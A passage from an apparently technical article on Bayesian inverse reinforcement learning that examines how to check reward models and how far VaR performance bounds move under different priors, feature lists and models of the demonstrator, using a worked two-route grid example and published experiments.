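| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in 10 of 12 cases | Correct weights, fairly high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence, no weights favoured | Even more probability on the lowest confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some give high confidence in the laptop feature, others low confidence | Low confidence, with the laptop feature slightly favoured |
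| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear favourite | Correct weights, fairly high confidence |

The first two rows show what the method should produce. In the third, some participants' paths around their own bodies also kept the cup clear of the laptop, so the robot's model fit their demonstrations well but inferred the wrong objective. The last row has the opposite problem, a poor fit even though the robot's list of features included the right one. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance to the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to table height immediately, but most people lowered it gradually.

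Another 12 people each made single pushes while the robot followed a fixed path without learning from them. The researchers then recomputed ĉ with different features on the robot's list. ĉ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). It clustered near zero for unexplained pushes but varied widely for explained ones, so a low ĉ for one push is not conclusive evidence that the list lacks the feature.

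In the user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The experimenters varied whether the robot knew the relevant feature and whether it estimated its confidence or always made the full update. They measured regret as the difference in feature values between the desired path and the robot's actual path. Estimating confidence significantly reduced regret when the robot didn't know the feature (p = 0.001). The two methods did about equally well when it knew the feature (p = 0.9991).

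Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. The published p-value is 0.0046, but the reported F-value of 9.15 and degrees of freedom give about 0.02. Participants' ratings of how well the robot completed the task or understood their wishes did not differ significantly between methods. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a correction it can't interpret still doesn't do what the person wants.

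None of these experiments computed a performance bound, and learning less from the demonstrations would not necessarily correct a bound that is too low. If the posterior in the two-route example returns to a uniform prior between 0 and 20, the bound rises from 2.9 to 16, above the true loss of 4. But neither the prior nor the posterior includes a penalty for noise, so widening the posterior would not correct the bound for a policy that walks beside the machine. Low confidence for every reward is therefore a reason to withhold the bound rather than recompute it with a wider posterior.

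### Predictive checks

A predictive check tests the reward class without estimating the confidence parameter for each input. The analyst draws rewards from the posterior, simulates demonstrations under each one, and compares the simulated and real demonstrations on a statistic, such as the share of trips that cross a red cell. If only 1 percent of the simulations give a value as extreme as the real one, something in the model is probably wrong.

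A check is too lenient if it uses the same demonstrations that the model was fitted to. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) therefore compare the simulations with data held out from fitting. In their example, a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients overfitted when the prior allowed very large coefficients, and only the check on held-out data rejected it.

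IRL researchers do hold out demonstrations, but often to compare methods. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, reports the log-likelihood of 100 held-out demonstrations under two competing methods. This shows which method predicts better, but both could still predict badly. A predictive check instead compares the demonstrations with a single model's predictions.

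The result depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Suppose the analyst fits the red and white weights to a long record with c = 1 and finds r = 5. The fitted model then predicts that the demonstrator will cross a red cell half the time when the detour is five white cells long. In 100 held-out choices with this detour, the demonstrator crosses red 50 times, exactly as predicted. But 45 of those crossings occur in the 50 choices beside the machine, and only 5 in the 50 choices elsewhere. The model predicts an expected difference of zero between the two places, with a standard deviation of 5 crossings, while the actual difference is 40.

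The fitted model therefore passes the check on the total share but fails badly when the choices are compared by place. This failure matters for the bound because the choices made away from the machine imply r = 7.2, so the evaluated policy loses 4.2 there, while the fitted model gives a loss near 2. The analyst can find this without having thought of noise. Location, time of day and demonstrator are usually recorded, and sorting the choices by any of them can reveal a pattern that the features miss.

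How the analyst splits the data also matters. If the held-out choices come from the same places as the rest, the check provides little evidence about other places. A harder test, and one closer to what the bound requires of the reward, is to fit the weights without any of the choices made beside the machine and then predict those choices.

Passing the check is weak evidence that the tail of the posterior is right. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a guide to fitting models through simulation, notes that a posterior collapsed onto the single best-fitting value might pass perfectly. A VaR computed from that posterior would be far too low if other values fit almost as well. In the two-route example, where red-cell costs of 10 and 20 predict almost the same choices, a posterior that wrongly excluded 20 would still pass.

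Gelman and Shalizi regard the prior as a testable part of a model because it affects the simulated data. In IRL, simulated demonstrations can test the probability the prior gives to each policy, but not its relative weighting of rewards inside the feasible set, since all those rewards lead to the same simulated demonstrations. They acknowledge in a footnote that even a model that passes every check can contain quantities that the data do not identify. They doubt that putting a prior on such quantities resolves the problem, and prefer to report the range of values compatible with the data.

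### Explanations for a poor fit

A failed check has several possible causes, one of which is computational. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a check of this kind cannot distinguish inaccurate inference from a model that is unable to produce the data. In Bayesian IRL, the MCMC sampler may have missed the region of weights that fits the demonstrations. The analyst can rule this out with fairly little computation by running the sampler from several starting points.

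Telling a missing feature from a careless demonstrator is harder. Both lower the estimated confidence, and Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot separate a wrong reward class from a wrong model of the human. The pattern of errors can help distinguish them. A careless demonstrator would make red crossings about as often beside the machine as elsewhere. If the noise were distracting, the demonstrator would choose more randomly there, pushing the share of red crossings towards one half. In the example the share beside the machine is 90 percent, so neither carelessness nor distraction explains it.

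But the demonstrator may not have seen the detour, perhaps because the machine blocks the view, and would then cross red there even if the noise didn't bother them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies such mistakes about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice, and a robot infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping. The error is easy to detect if the person does something the robot's model treats as impossible. Otherwise the robot can assign high probability to a badly wrong reward, even though the right one is in its class. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of errors.

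### A good fit with a missing feature

The reward class can also fit the demonstrations when a feature is missing. If the machine was off during every demonstration, no statistic computed from the demonstrator's choices can reveal that noise is missing from the features.

The other case is a missing feature that always accompanies a known one, as with the participants whose paths avoided both their bodies and the laptop. Suppose every red cell in the demonstrations was also noisy, with a penalty of 2 for the colour and 6 for the noise. An analyst without a noise feature infers a penalty of 8 for red, which predicts every demonstrated choice correctly. At a new site, the noisy machine stands beside a white cell, and the policy crosses that cell to avoid three quiet white ones. Each white cell has a penalty of 1 without noise, so the analyst thinks the policy chose the better path and computes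 a loss of zero. The noisy cell's true penalty is 7, compared with 3 for the quiet path, so the loss is 4.

In Bobu and colleagues' experiment, the problem became visible when participants chose paths without regard to the laptop, because no feature on the robot's list explained those choices. The researchers conclude that detecting a missing feature takes many varied demonstrations, and more when the reward class is richer, since a rich class usually contains some reward that fits.

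### Rich classes and testable ones

A reward class can be so rich that no behaviour could rule it out. Suppose the reward may take any value for each action in each state. For any deterministic policy, the class then includes a reward that gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to all others. Following the policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal. For example, walking in circles all day is optimal under a reward for walking in circles. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention this construction as a pathological case.

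Assuming a demonstrator who makes errors doesn't help. If the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and π_max(s) is the probability of the most frequent action there, the reward

r(s, a) = −log(π_max(s)/π(a|s))/c

makes a softmax demonstrator with confidence parameter c behave in exactly this way. The most frequent action has a reward of zero in every state, so the best possible return is zero everywhere, and each Q-value equals the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues prove a stronger result for a closely related model, in which the agent gains a bonus for varying its actions. Any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for infinitely many rewards, one for each way of assigning long-run values to the states.

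In a grid of 100 cells with four actions each, the demonstrator's policy consists of 300 independent probabilities, because the four in each cell sum to 1. A reward class with a separate reward for each action in each cell has 400 unknowns, enough to match any such policy and leave 100 free. A class with only eight feature weights can match only a small fraction of the possible policies.

| Rewards allowed, with c known | Unknowns | Probabilities to match | Can behaviour refute the class? |
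|---|---|---|---|
| Any value for each action in each cell | 400 | 300 | No |
| Any value for each cell | 100 | 300 | Yes |
| Weighted sums of eight features | 8 | 300 | Yes, more easily |

These counts assume that the demonstrations reveal the softmax policy in every cell, which a few demonstrations won't do. If the demonstrator is optimal, the analyst must also exclude constant rewards, because they make every policy optimal and any class containing them could therefore explain any demonstrations.

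Economists reached the same conclusion about models of people who make choices over time. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) says that the unrestricted model "has no empirical content" because it can explain any choice data. Data can reject the model if the analyst adds exclusion restrictions, such as the assumption that an option has the same immediate utility in two different states. Even then, the model may still be very flexible. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that when people give extra weight to the present, any pair of discount factors that satisfies two such restrictions can still fit the choices with some set of utilities.

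A feature list imposes such restrictions, since any two cells with the same feature values must have the same reward. Each restriction is one more way the demonstrations could contradict the class, but it may also be false. Adding features or letting every cell have its own reward makes the class more likely to contain the true reward, but leaves fewer ways to discover that it doesn't. It also enlarges the feasible set, so the bound depends more on the prior.

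Gelman and Shalizi think every model in social science, their field, is false and that enough data would reject any of them. They check models to find errors that would spoil a particular inference. A small reward class that fails a check may still give a usable bound if the misfit barely affects the loss. The bound from a rich class may be useless even if the class passes.

Passing the check is stronger evidence for the reward class the more often the check would reject the class if it were wrong. This rejection rate is called the severity of the test. The analyst can estimate it by adding a feature of a given size that the class lacks to the reward, generating demonstrations, and counting how often the check rejects the class. In the example with 50 choices in each place, if the noise shifted the share of red crossings only to 60 percent beside the machine and 40 percent elsewhere, a check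 at the usual 5 percent level would miss the effect about half the time.

If the machine was off in every demonstration, the check would reject the class exactly as often as if the demonstrator didn't mind noise, however much they hate it. Demonstrations can therefore refute a reward class when the missing feature varied, changed what the demonstrator did, and did not always occur with a feature on the list. A good fit alone cannot confirm that the true reward is in the class.

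## Measuring how far the bound moves when the assumptions change

Even if a reward class passes every check, the analyst still has to use judgement about the upper tail of the prior and any feature the demonstrations never tested. The analyst can measure how much the bound depends on these judgements by changing an assumption and recomputing the bound. Researchers have done this for only some of the assumptions behind a Bayesian bound.

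### Published experiments

Brown and Niekum varied the confidence parameter c and the policy under evaluation. They tested c on 200 grids with simulated demonstrators who took an optimal action 80 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. The bounds became tighter as c increased. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound, but at c = 50 the bounds often fell below the true loss. Earlier studies of expert demonstrators had used values between 25 and 500, so an analyst who reused one of these for a less reliable demonstrator could easily report a bound that is too low.

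Their explanation is that at c = 50 the method overfits to the noise because it treats the demonstrations as optimal. A rough calculation shows why this lowers the bound. With four actions, one of them optimal, these demonstrators choose the best action 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. A softmax model reproduces this 17 to 1 ratio if the best action's Q-value is higher by ln(17)/c, which is 0.28 at c = 10 and 0.06 at c = 50. A high c therefore makes both the demonstrator's mistakes and the evaluated policy's mistakes seem to lose little value. No value of c is exactly right here, because these demonstrators make disastrous mistakes as often as harmless ones, while a softmax demonstrator mostly avoids the disastrous ones.

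The effect of the evaluated policy was tested by taking the optimal policy under the true reward and switching it to a worse action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, coverage fell as the policy got worse, except for the very conservative 0.99-VaR bound. With nine demonstrations, coverage stayed above 95 percent even for the worst policies.

Changing the quantile α changed the bound less in their experiments than changing the prior did in the two-route example, where the bound moved by a factor of sixteen. For policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, moving from the 0.95-VaR to the 0.99-VaR raised the average bound from 0.94 to 1.14 with one demonstration and from 0.13 to 0.15 with nine.

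Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout, and Brown reports in his 2020 dissertation that he assumed flat priors in all his experiments on these bounds. Therefore, neither work measures how much the prior moves the bound.

Theorists have studied how errors in the model of the demonstrator affect the inferred reward, but not how they affect a performance bound. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the demonstrator and the assumed model in every state can lead to a very wrong reward. They consider this unlikely in practice, because their proof alters the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the observed actions. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they show that the expected squared error in the reward parameters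 is at most proportional to the error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* objects that Hong and colleagues leave this condition mostly unexamined, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. It concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

### Rerunning with other priors

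The simplest sensitivity analysis is to repeat the whole calculation with a different prior, keeping the demonstrations, the features and the evaluated policy the same. The alternative priors should differ mainly in their upper tails, which affect the bound most. The analyst should ignore differences between the bounds that are no larger than the sampling error.

A few reruns show only what happens under the priors that the analyst thought of. It is often more useful to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the operator will deploy the policy that crosses a red cell only if its 0.95-VaR is at most two white-cell costs. If the prior on r, the cost of a red cell, is uniform between 0 and U, and the demonstrator is optimal, the bound is

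1 + 0.95(U − 1) − 3 = 0.95U − 2.95

The bound stays below 2 as long as U is less than about 5.2. The policy passes under the uniform prior on 0 to 5, with a bound of 1.8, but would fail if the upper limit were 5.5. Under an exponential prior, the bound reaches 2 when the mean is about 1.3. Someone who knows the floor would find it easier to judge whether a red cell might be worse than 5.2 white ones than to judge a probability distribution.

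### Reweighting existing samples

Rerunning the sampler for each prior is slow when every proposal requires solving a decision process, but the analyst can often reuse the samples from the first run. The likelihood of the demonstrations under a given reward doesn't depend on the prior. To replace the original prior P₀ with another prior P₁, the analyst therefore only has to give each sampled reward R_i the weight

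w_i = P₁(R_i) / P₀(R_i)

The rest of the procedure uses the stored policy losses.

1. Divide the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.
2. Sort the losses in ascending order, keeping each weight with its loss.
3. Add up the weights from the smallest loss upwards until the sum reaches 0.95. The loss at that point estimates the new 0.95-VaR.

Both priors must be densities over the same quantity. For example, a uniform prior on two nonnegative cost weights that sum to 1 has a density proportional to 1/(1 + r)² in terms of their ratio r.

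If the two priors differ a lot, a few samples may carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are equal, and falls to 1 when one sample has all the weight. The next table shows the results of reweighting 1,000 independent draws from the posterior under the uniform prior on 0 to 20 to each of the other three priors used earlier. The last column gives the number of draws that determine the tail, which are those above the new 0.95 quantile that still have positive weight.

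| New prior on r | Correct 0.95-VaR, in white-cell costs | Effective sample size | Draws above the new quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original draws) | 16.1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 10 | 5.9 | 310 | 57 |
| Uniform, 0 to 5 | 1.8 | 211 | 11 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 105 | 842 |

The effective sample size alone is a poor guide to the accuracy of a VaR estimate. The exponential prior has the lowest effective sample size in the table, but hundreds of draws fall in its tail, so its 0.95-VaR estimate is about as accurate as one from 1,000 direct draws. The estimate for the uniform prior on 0 to 5 is less certain because only about 11 draws lie beyond the quantile.

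Reweighting in the other direction, from the exponential prior to the uniform prior on 0 to 20, fails. If the analyst has 1,000 draws from the posterior under the exponential prior, the largest r among them is typically about 8. After reweighting, the 0.95-VaR comes out near 5, because no draw has a larger loss. The correct value is 16.1. The effective sample size is usually about 20, which is low enough to be a warning but doesn't indicate how far off the bound is. An analyst who plans to compare several priors should therefore sample under the one with the longest tail and reweight to the others.

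The same method works for the confidence parameter c, with the ratio of likelihoods as the weight. Optimal Q-values don't depend on c, so an analyst who stored them for the demonstrated states can compute the likelihood at any c without solving a decision process again. But with many demonstrations, even a modest change in c can put nearly all the weight on a few samples.

### Changing the feature list

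Reweighting cannot add a feature, because the existing samples contain no weights for it. It usually cannot remove one either, because hardly any samples have a weight of exactly zero for that feature. The analyst therefore has to refit the model for each feature list.

Dropping the features one at a time shows which of them affect the bound. But if the bound falls when a feature is dropped, that doesn't show the feature was unnecessary, as with noise in the two-route example. Comparing feature lists is therefore informative only if the shorter list explains the demonstrations as well as the longer one and the analyst has some reason outside the demonstrations to think the dropped feature can safely be left out.

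Dropping features also doesn't test for properties that were never on the list. The analyst can test for these by adding a hypothetical feature that is present only in states that the evaluated policy visits and the demonstrator did not. The demonstrations provide no information about its weight, so the analyst sets the weight by hand and increases it until the decision changes. Suppose the red cell at the detour has an unlisted drawback that adds a penalty u. The loss there becomes r + u − 3 whenever that is positive, and under the uniform prior on 0 to 5 the bound rises from 1.8 to 1.8 + u. A drawback with a fifth of a white cell's penalty would be enough to reach the operator's limit of 2. If the operator thinks a hidden drawback of that size is quite possible, the policy's pass gives little assurance.

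### Leaving part of the prior open

Instead of comparing a handful of priors, the analyst can define a whole class of them and find the largest bound that any member gives. Giacomini and colleagues, in their review of robust Bayesian methods, call this a global analysis, as opposed to a local one, which measures how fast a result changes when the prior changes very slightly. One much-studied class is the ε-contaminated set. It contains every prior of the form

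P = (1 − ε)·P₀ + ε·Q

where P₀ is the prior that the analyst would otherwise use, and Q can be any distribution at all. An analyst who is 90 percent happy with P₀ might choose ε = 0.1.

Take the uniform prior on 0 to 5 as P₀. The demonstration rules out r below 1, which leaves 80 percent of its probability. The 0.95 quantile is 4.8, so r exceeds 4.8 with a posterior probability of 5 percent. To make that probability as large as possible, Q must put all its weight above 4.8. Under P₀, the prior probability of exceeding 4.8 is 0.04, so with ε = 0.1 the posterior probability becomes

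(0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.136/0.82 = 16.6%

The arbitrary tenth of the prior gains importance because the demonstration removes a fifth of P₀ and none of Q.

The bound itself changes less smoothly. If Q puts all its weight on the largest r the analyst allows, the posterior probability of that value is ε/((1 − ε) × 0.8 + ε). Once this probability exceeds 5 percent, at ε ≈ 0.04, the 0.95-VaR equals the largest loss allowed.

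| Arbitrary share ε | Largest probability that r exceeds 4.8 | Largest 0.95-VaR if r is at most 5 | Largest 0.95-VaR if r is at most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1% | 6.2% | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 3% | 8.5% | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 5% | 10.9% | 2.00 | 17 |
| 10% | 16.6% | 2.00 | 17 |

A local analysis would miss the jump in the last column. For small ε the bound rises by about 0.05 per percentage point, which extrapolates to about 2.3 at ε = 0.1, but the actual bound there is 17. The jump occurs because the VaR is a quantile, so it does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Brown and Niekum note that other risk measures could replace the VaR, such as the conditional VaR, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. The conditional VaR would show the sensitivity earlier, since an arbitrary share of only 1 percent can raise it from 1.9 to 5.7 when r is limited to 20.

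The 0.99-VaR jumps at ε ≈ 0.008. A smaller error in the tail is enough to determine the result at a more cautious quantile, so using one requires more confidence in the prior.

Few people would defend a prior that puts 10 percent of its weight on a single extreme value, so statisticians have also studied narrower classes, such as priors with a single peak. Suppose r cannot exceed 20 and Q must have a density that never rises as r increases, so that a higher cost is never more probable than a lower one. The worst choice of Q is then the uniform distribution on 0 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the largest 0.95-VaR is 8.85, about half of what an unrestricted Q allows but still almost five times the original bound.

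### Priors close to a benchmark

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, measure how far a prior P is from a benchmark P₀ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/P₀) when values are drawn from P. They consider every prior whose divergence from the benchmark is at most a radius λ. They apply this limit only to the part of the prior that data cannot revise, which in IRL is the weighting of rewards inside the feasible set, and leave the rest of the prior unchanged.

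They show that the worst prior in such a class, the one that maximizes the average of a quantity f, is proportional to the benchmark density times exp(f/κ), with κ chosen to use up the allowed divergence. When f's average is the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold, this prior multiplies the density of every reward whose loss is above the threshold by one factor and the density of every other reward by a smaller one.

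The largest 0.95-VaR therefore follows from a single equation. Let p be the benchmark's posterior probability that the loss exceeds some threshold. The worst prior in the class can raise that probability to 5 percent if

0.05·ln(0.05/p) + 0.95·ln(0.95/(1 − p)) = λ

Solving for p gives the largest 0.95-VaR in the class, which is the benchmark's own VaR at the higher quantile 1 − p. For λ = 0.01, that is the 0.975-VaR. An analyst who knows the demonstrator's policy can compute it from the sorted losses without new sampling, if there are enough draws that far into the tail. The next table applies the equation to three benchmarks in the two-route example.

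| Radius λ | Largest probability of exceeding the original bound | Benchmark quantile to use | Exponential, mean 1 | Uniform, 0 to 5 | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.975 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 13% | 0.992 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.997 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.999999 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The bound for the uniform prior on 0 to 5 never rises above 2, which makes the prior look more robust than it is. A prior with finite divergence from the benchmark cannot give any probability to values that the benchmark excludes, so r cannot exceed 5 at any radius. Giacomini and colleagues prove that, for a benchmark with a bounded range, only the edges of that range matter as the radius grows. The benchmark should therefore cover every reward that the analyst is not prepared to rule out. The contaminated set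 does not have this restriction, because Q can place its weight anywhere.

The radius has no natural scale, so the same paper suggests choosing it using a quantity people have opinions about. The analyst computes the range of that quantity across the class for several radii and picks the radius whose range best matches what is known. Suppose the benchmark is the exponential prior, which gives a 5 percent probability that r exceeds 4 when the demonstrator prefers white. If people who know the floor would accept any value for that probability up to about 17 percent, the table gives a radius of 0.1 and a bound of 3.9 instead of 1.0.

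When the demonstrator's policy is uncertain, the paper's algorithm repeats the calculation for each plausible value of what can be learned from the data, then averages the results. In IRL, that means drawing many rewards from the feasible set of each plausible policy. The usual sampler instead draws rewards from the whole posterior, so it may provide only one reward for a given policy. The analyst doesn't have to perturb the distribution of every reward weight, because the paper proves that perturbing only the distribution of the quantity of interest, here the policy loss, gives the same worst case.

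### Allowing every prior on the feasible set

The widest class, which the economists call full ambiguity, keeps the prior over policies fixed and allows every distribution over rewards in the feasible set. If the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy, the largest VaR in this class is the largest loss in the feasible set, whatever the quantile, because some prior puts all its weight on the worst reward. If the policy is uncertain, the analyst can find the largest loss for each sampled policy and take the 0.95 quantile of those losses.

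For an optimal demonstrator and a reward that is linear in its features, linear programming can find the largest loss. It finds the weights w that maximize w·(μ* − μ(π)), the difference in return between the demonstrator's policy and the evaluated one. Each action the demonstrator did not take adds a constraint that this action is no better under w than the one taken. A final constraint limits the sum of the weights' absolute values to 1. A grid of 81 cells with four actions each has 243 action constraints, which a computer can handle easily.

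The result is never larger than the worst-case feature-count bound, which maximizes the same expression without the constraints on actions. In the driving task, that bound allowed for a demonstrator who cared only about lanes. The constraints would exclude that demonstrator if changing lanes to avoid other cars would have lowered the reward under the demonstrator's weights.

Full ambiguity often gives a bound too high to be useful. With the penalty for a white cell fixed at 1, the policy that crosses the red cell, whose penalty is r, can lose any amount. But the same calculation for the other policy, a detour over three white cells, can still be enough to choose between them. The detour is a mistake only if r is below 3, and the demonstration shows that r is above 1, so its loss is always less than 2. An operator who accepts a loss of 2 can therefore choose the detour without any prior on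 the feasible set.

### Brittle conclusions

In an ε-contaminated set of priors, the small share of the prior that is left arbitrary can gain more influence over the bound as the demonstrations become more informative.

Suppose 1 percent of the prior is an arbitrary distribution Q and the rest is P₀, and let m be the probability that P₀ gives to the feasible set. If Q puts all its probability on the feasible set, its share of the posterior is 0.01/(0.99m + 0.01). In the two-route example m is 0.8, so the share is 1.2 percent. Suppose further demonstrations settle the weights of several other features but still allow any r above 1. Each demonstration makes m much smaller, but Q can consist of weights that fit all the demonstrations and also penalize red extremely heavily.

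| Probability of the feasible set under P₀ | Posterior share of an arbitrary 1% of the prior |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Once m falls below about 19 percent, the arbitrary 1 percent of the prior determines the 0.95-VaR. The bound can then be as large as the largest loss allowed, even though the other 99 percent of the prior is unchanged.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan proved much more general results of this kind, which they called Bayesian brittleness. Hong and colleagues summarize Owhadi et al.'s 2015 paper as showing that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions about the quantity of interest. The worst cases come from priors that make the observed data very improbable unless that quantity is close to its extreme. Hong and colleagues prove their own negative result in a similar way, using a demonstrator who differs from the model at exactly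 the observed actions.

The effect comes from ordinary Bayesian updating. If two hypotheses start out equally probable and one predicts the data four times as well, its probability rises to 80 percent, or to 99 percent if it predicts them a hundred times as well. A class of models that lets an adversary choose which hypotheses predict the data well can therefore produce almost any conclusion. The analyst could prevent this by requiring all hypotheses to predict the data about equally well, but would then learn almost nothing from the data.

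Whether a conclusion is brittle depends partly on which changes to the model the analyst regards as small. Hong and colleagues cite 2020 work by Sprungk, which found that Bayesian inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models. For example, moving 1 percent of the prior to an extreme reward is a small change by one measure, but an infinitely large one by the Kullback–Leibler measure if the benchmark excluded that reward.

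Giacomini and colleagues avoid the problem in a way that suits IRL better. They point out that a wide range of posteriors may reflect priors that fit the data badly instead of a lack of information. All the priors in their class give the observed data the same probability, because they differ only in the part that data cannot revise. The same restriction works for contamination. If the arbitrary share only redistributes probability inside each feasible set, a share of 1 percent in the prior is still 1 percent of the posterior after any number of demonstrations. With a share of 10 percent, the probability that r exceeds 4.8 in the two-route example is at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5 percent, instead of 16.6 percent. When the arbitrary share exceeds 5 percent, the 0.95-VaR reaches the largest loss allowed.

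Brittleness therefore affects how an analyst should test a Bayesian bound, but it is not a reason to give up on such bounds. An unrestricted search over priors or models of the demonstrator may find a very large bound that depends on a coincidence between the prior and the demonstrations. Restricting the search to the feasible set rules out such coincidences. If the bound still varies widely, the demonstrations leave the loss undetermined.

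### Reporting a bound

Giacomini and colleagues recommend that economists publish the results for a class of priors alongside the usual single-prior results. Anyone reporting a performance bound should also describe its inputs in terms that someone who knows the task can dispute, and state how much each input would have to change to reverse the decision. The next table gives this information for the policy that crosses the red cell, assuming the operator accepts a 0.95-VaR of up to 2.

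| What to state | Two-route example |
|---|---|
| Unit of loss | The cost of one white cell |
| Model of the demonstrator | Always optimal |
| Reward features | Red and white; noise and other properties of a cell have no cost |
| Reward prior, as a trade-off | One red cell is as bad as 0 to 5 white ones, all values equally probable |
| Bound | 0.95-VaR of 1.8 |
| Range over other priors | 1.0 to 16.1 over the four priors compared earlier |
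| Class of priors | With 10% of the prior arbitrary, up to 2 if r is at most 5 and up to 17 if r is at most 20 |
| Every prior on the feasible set | No finite bound |
| Smallest changes that reverse the decision | An upper limit on r above 5.2, or an unlisted drawback worth more than 0.2 at the red cell |
| Sampling error | None, because the calculation is exact |

When the bound comes from MCMC, the last row should give the number of draws, their effective sample size, and the number of draws beyond the quantile. If the demonstrator might make mistakes, the table should also give the assumed value of c and the bound at a lower and a higher value.

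The analyst can also publish the sampled rewards with their prior densities and policy losses. A reader who disagrees with the prior could then reweight the samples and compute another bound without solving the decision process again, as long as the original prior covered the rewards the reader has in mind.

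## What simulations and user studies show about accuracy

Recomputing a bound under other priors and feature lists shows how much the bound depends on them, but not whether the original bound was high enough. Researchers can check that only when they know the true reward. In most published tests they created that reward themselves, so the results depend on how they chose it and whether they gave the method the right features.

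### Two hundred random grids

Brown and Niekum ran their main test on 200 random grids of 9 by 9 cells, in which each cell has one of eight features. A move goes in the intended direction 70 percent of the time and to one side otherwise. For each grid, they drew the true weights uniformly from all vectors of weights whose absolute values sum to 1, which is also the prior their method uses. They computed the best policy under those weights, generated demonstrations of 100 steps from it, and gave the method the correct list of features. Because the simulated demonstrators made no mistakes, Brown and Niekum set the confidence parameter c to 100.

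The table gives the average bounds and their coverage for policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, along with Syed and Schapire's older bound.

| Bound | One demonstration | Five | Nine | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

The older bounds are useless on these grids because they exceed the largest possible loss. The absolute weights sum to 1, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, and the best policy and the evaluated policy start in the same cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss therefore can't exceed 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, whatever the weights are. An analyst with no demonstrations could give a better bound than 47.5. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives lower values for eight features, about 102, 46 and 34, but these are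 also far above 9.) The VaR bound of 0.94 after one demonstration is informative, since it is about a tenth of the largest possible loss.

Brown and Niekum also measured the average bound error, which is the bound minus the true loss. This average shows how tight the bounds are, but a few bounds that are much too low can go unnoticed when bounds that are too high dominate it.

### Why coverage is high when the truth comes from the prior

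Probability theory predicts good coverage in this test. If the true reward comes from the prior and the demonstrator behaves as the likelihood assumes, the true reward follows the posterior exactly, given any demonstrations D. The bound therefore holds with probability at least α for each D, and so also on average:

P(loss ≤ VaR(D)) = E[P(loss ≤ VaR(D) | D)] ≥ α

The method's sampling settings allow a more precise prediction of coverage. If the method draws 495 independent rewards from the posterior, the true reward behaves like one more draw, so the true loss is equally likely to take any of the 496 places in the combined list, ignoring ties. The algorithm returns the 478th smallest sampled loss, so the expected coverage is 478/496, or 96.4 percent. With 200 grids, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the observed 98 percent is unsurprising. For the 0.99-VaR, the algorithm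 returns the 494th smallest loss, so the expected coverage is 99.6 percent. These predictions are approximate because the MCMC draws are not fully independent and the softmax model allows rare mistakes that these demonstrators never made.

The argument works for any prior, however implausible. In the two-route example, the exponential prior and the uniform prior on 0 to 20 give very different bounds, but each bound has 95 percent coverage when the true costs are drawn from the prior that produced it. Both would pass the test, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also can't reveal a missing feature if the simulated demonstrator's reward depends only on the listed features.

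The test does check the computation. On their 100 grids, where the true rewards also came from the prior, Bajgar and colleagues counted how often a 90 percent posterior interval contained a cell's true reward. It did so 89 percent of the time with MCMC sampling and 90 percent with their own faster approximation, but only 52 percent with an earlier approximation called AVRIL. They had tuned AVRIL's main setting on ten other grids to match the MCMC results as closely as possible, so its poor coverage points to a fault in the approximation itself. The study tested only intervals for the rewards of single cells, not bounds on a policy's loss.

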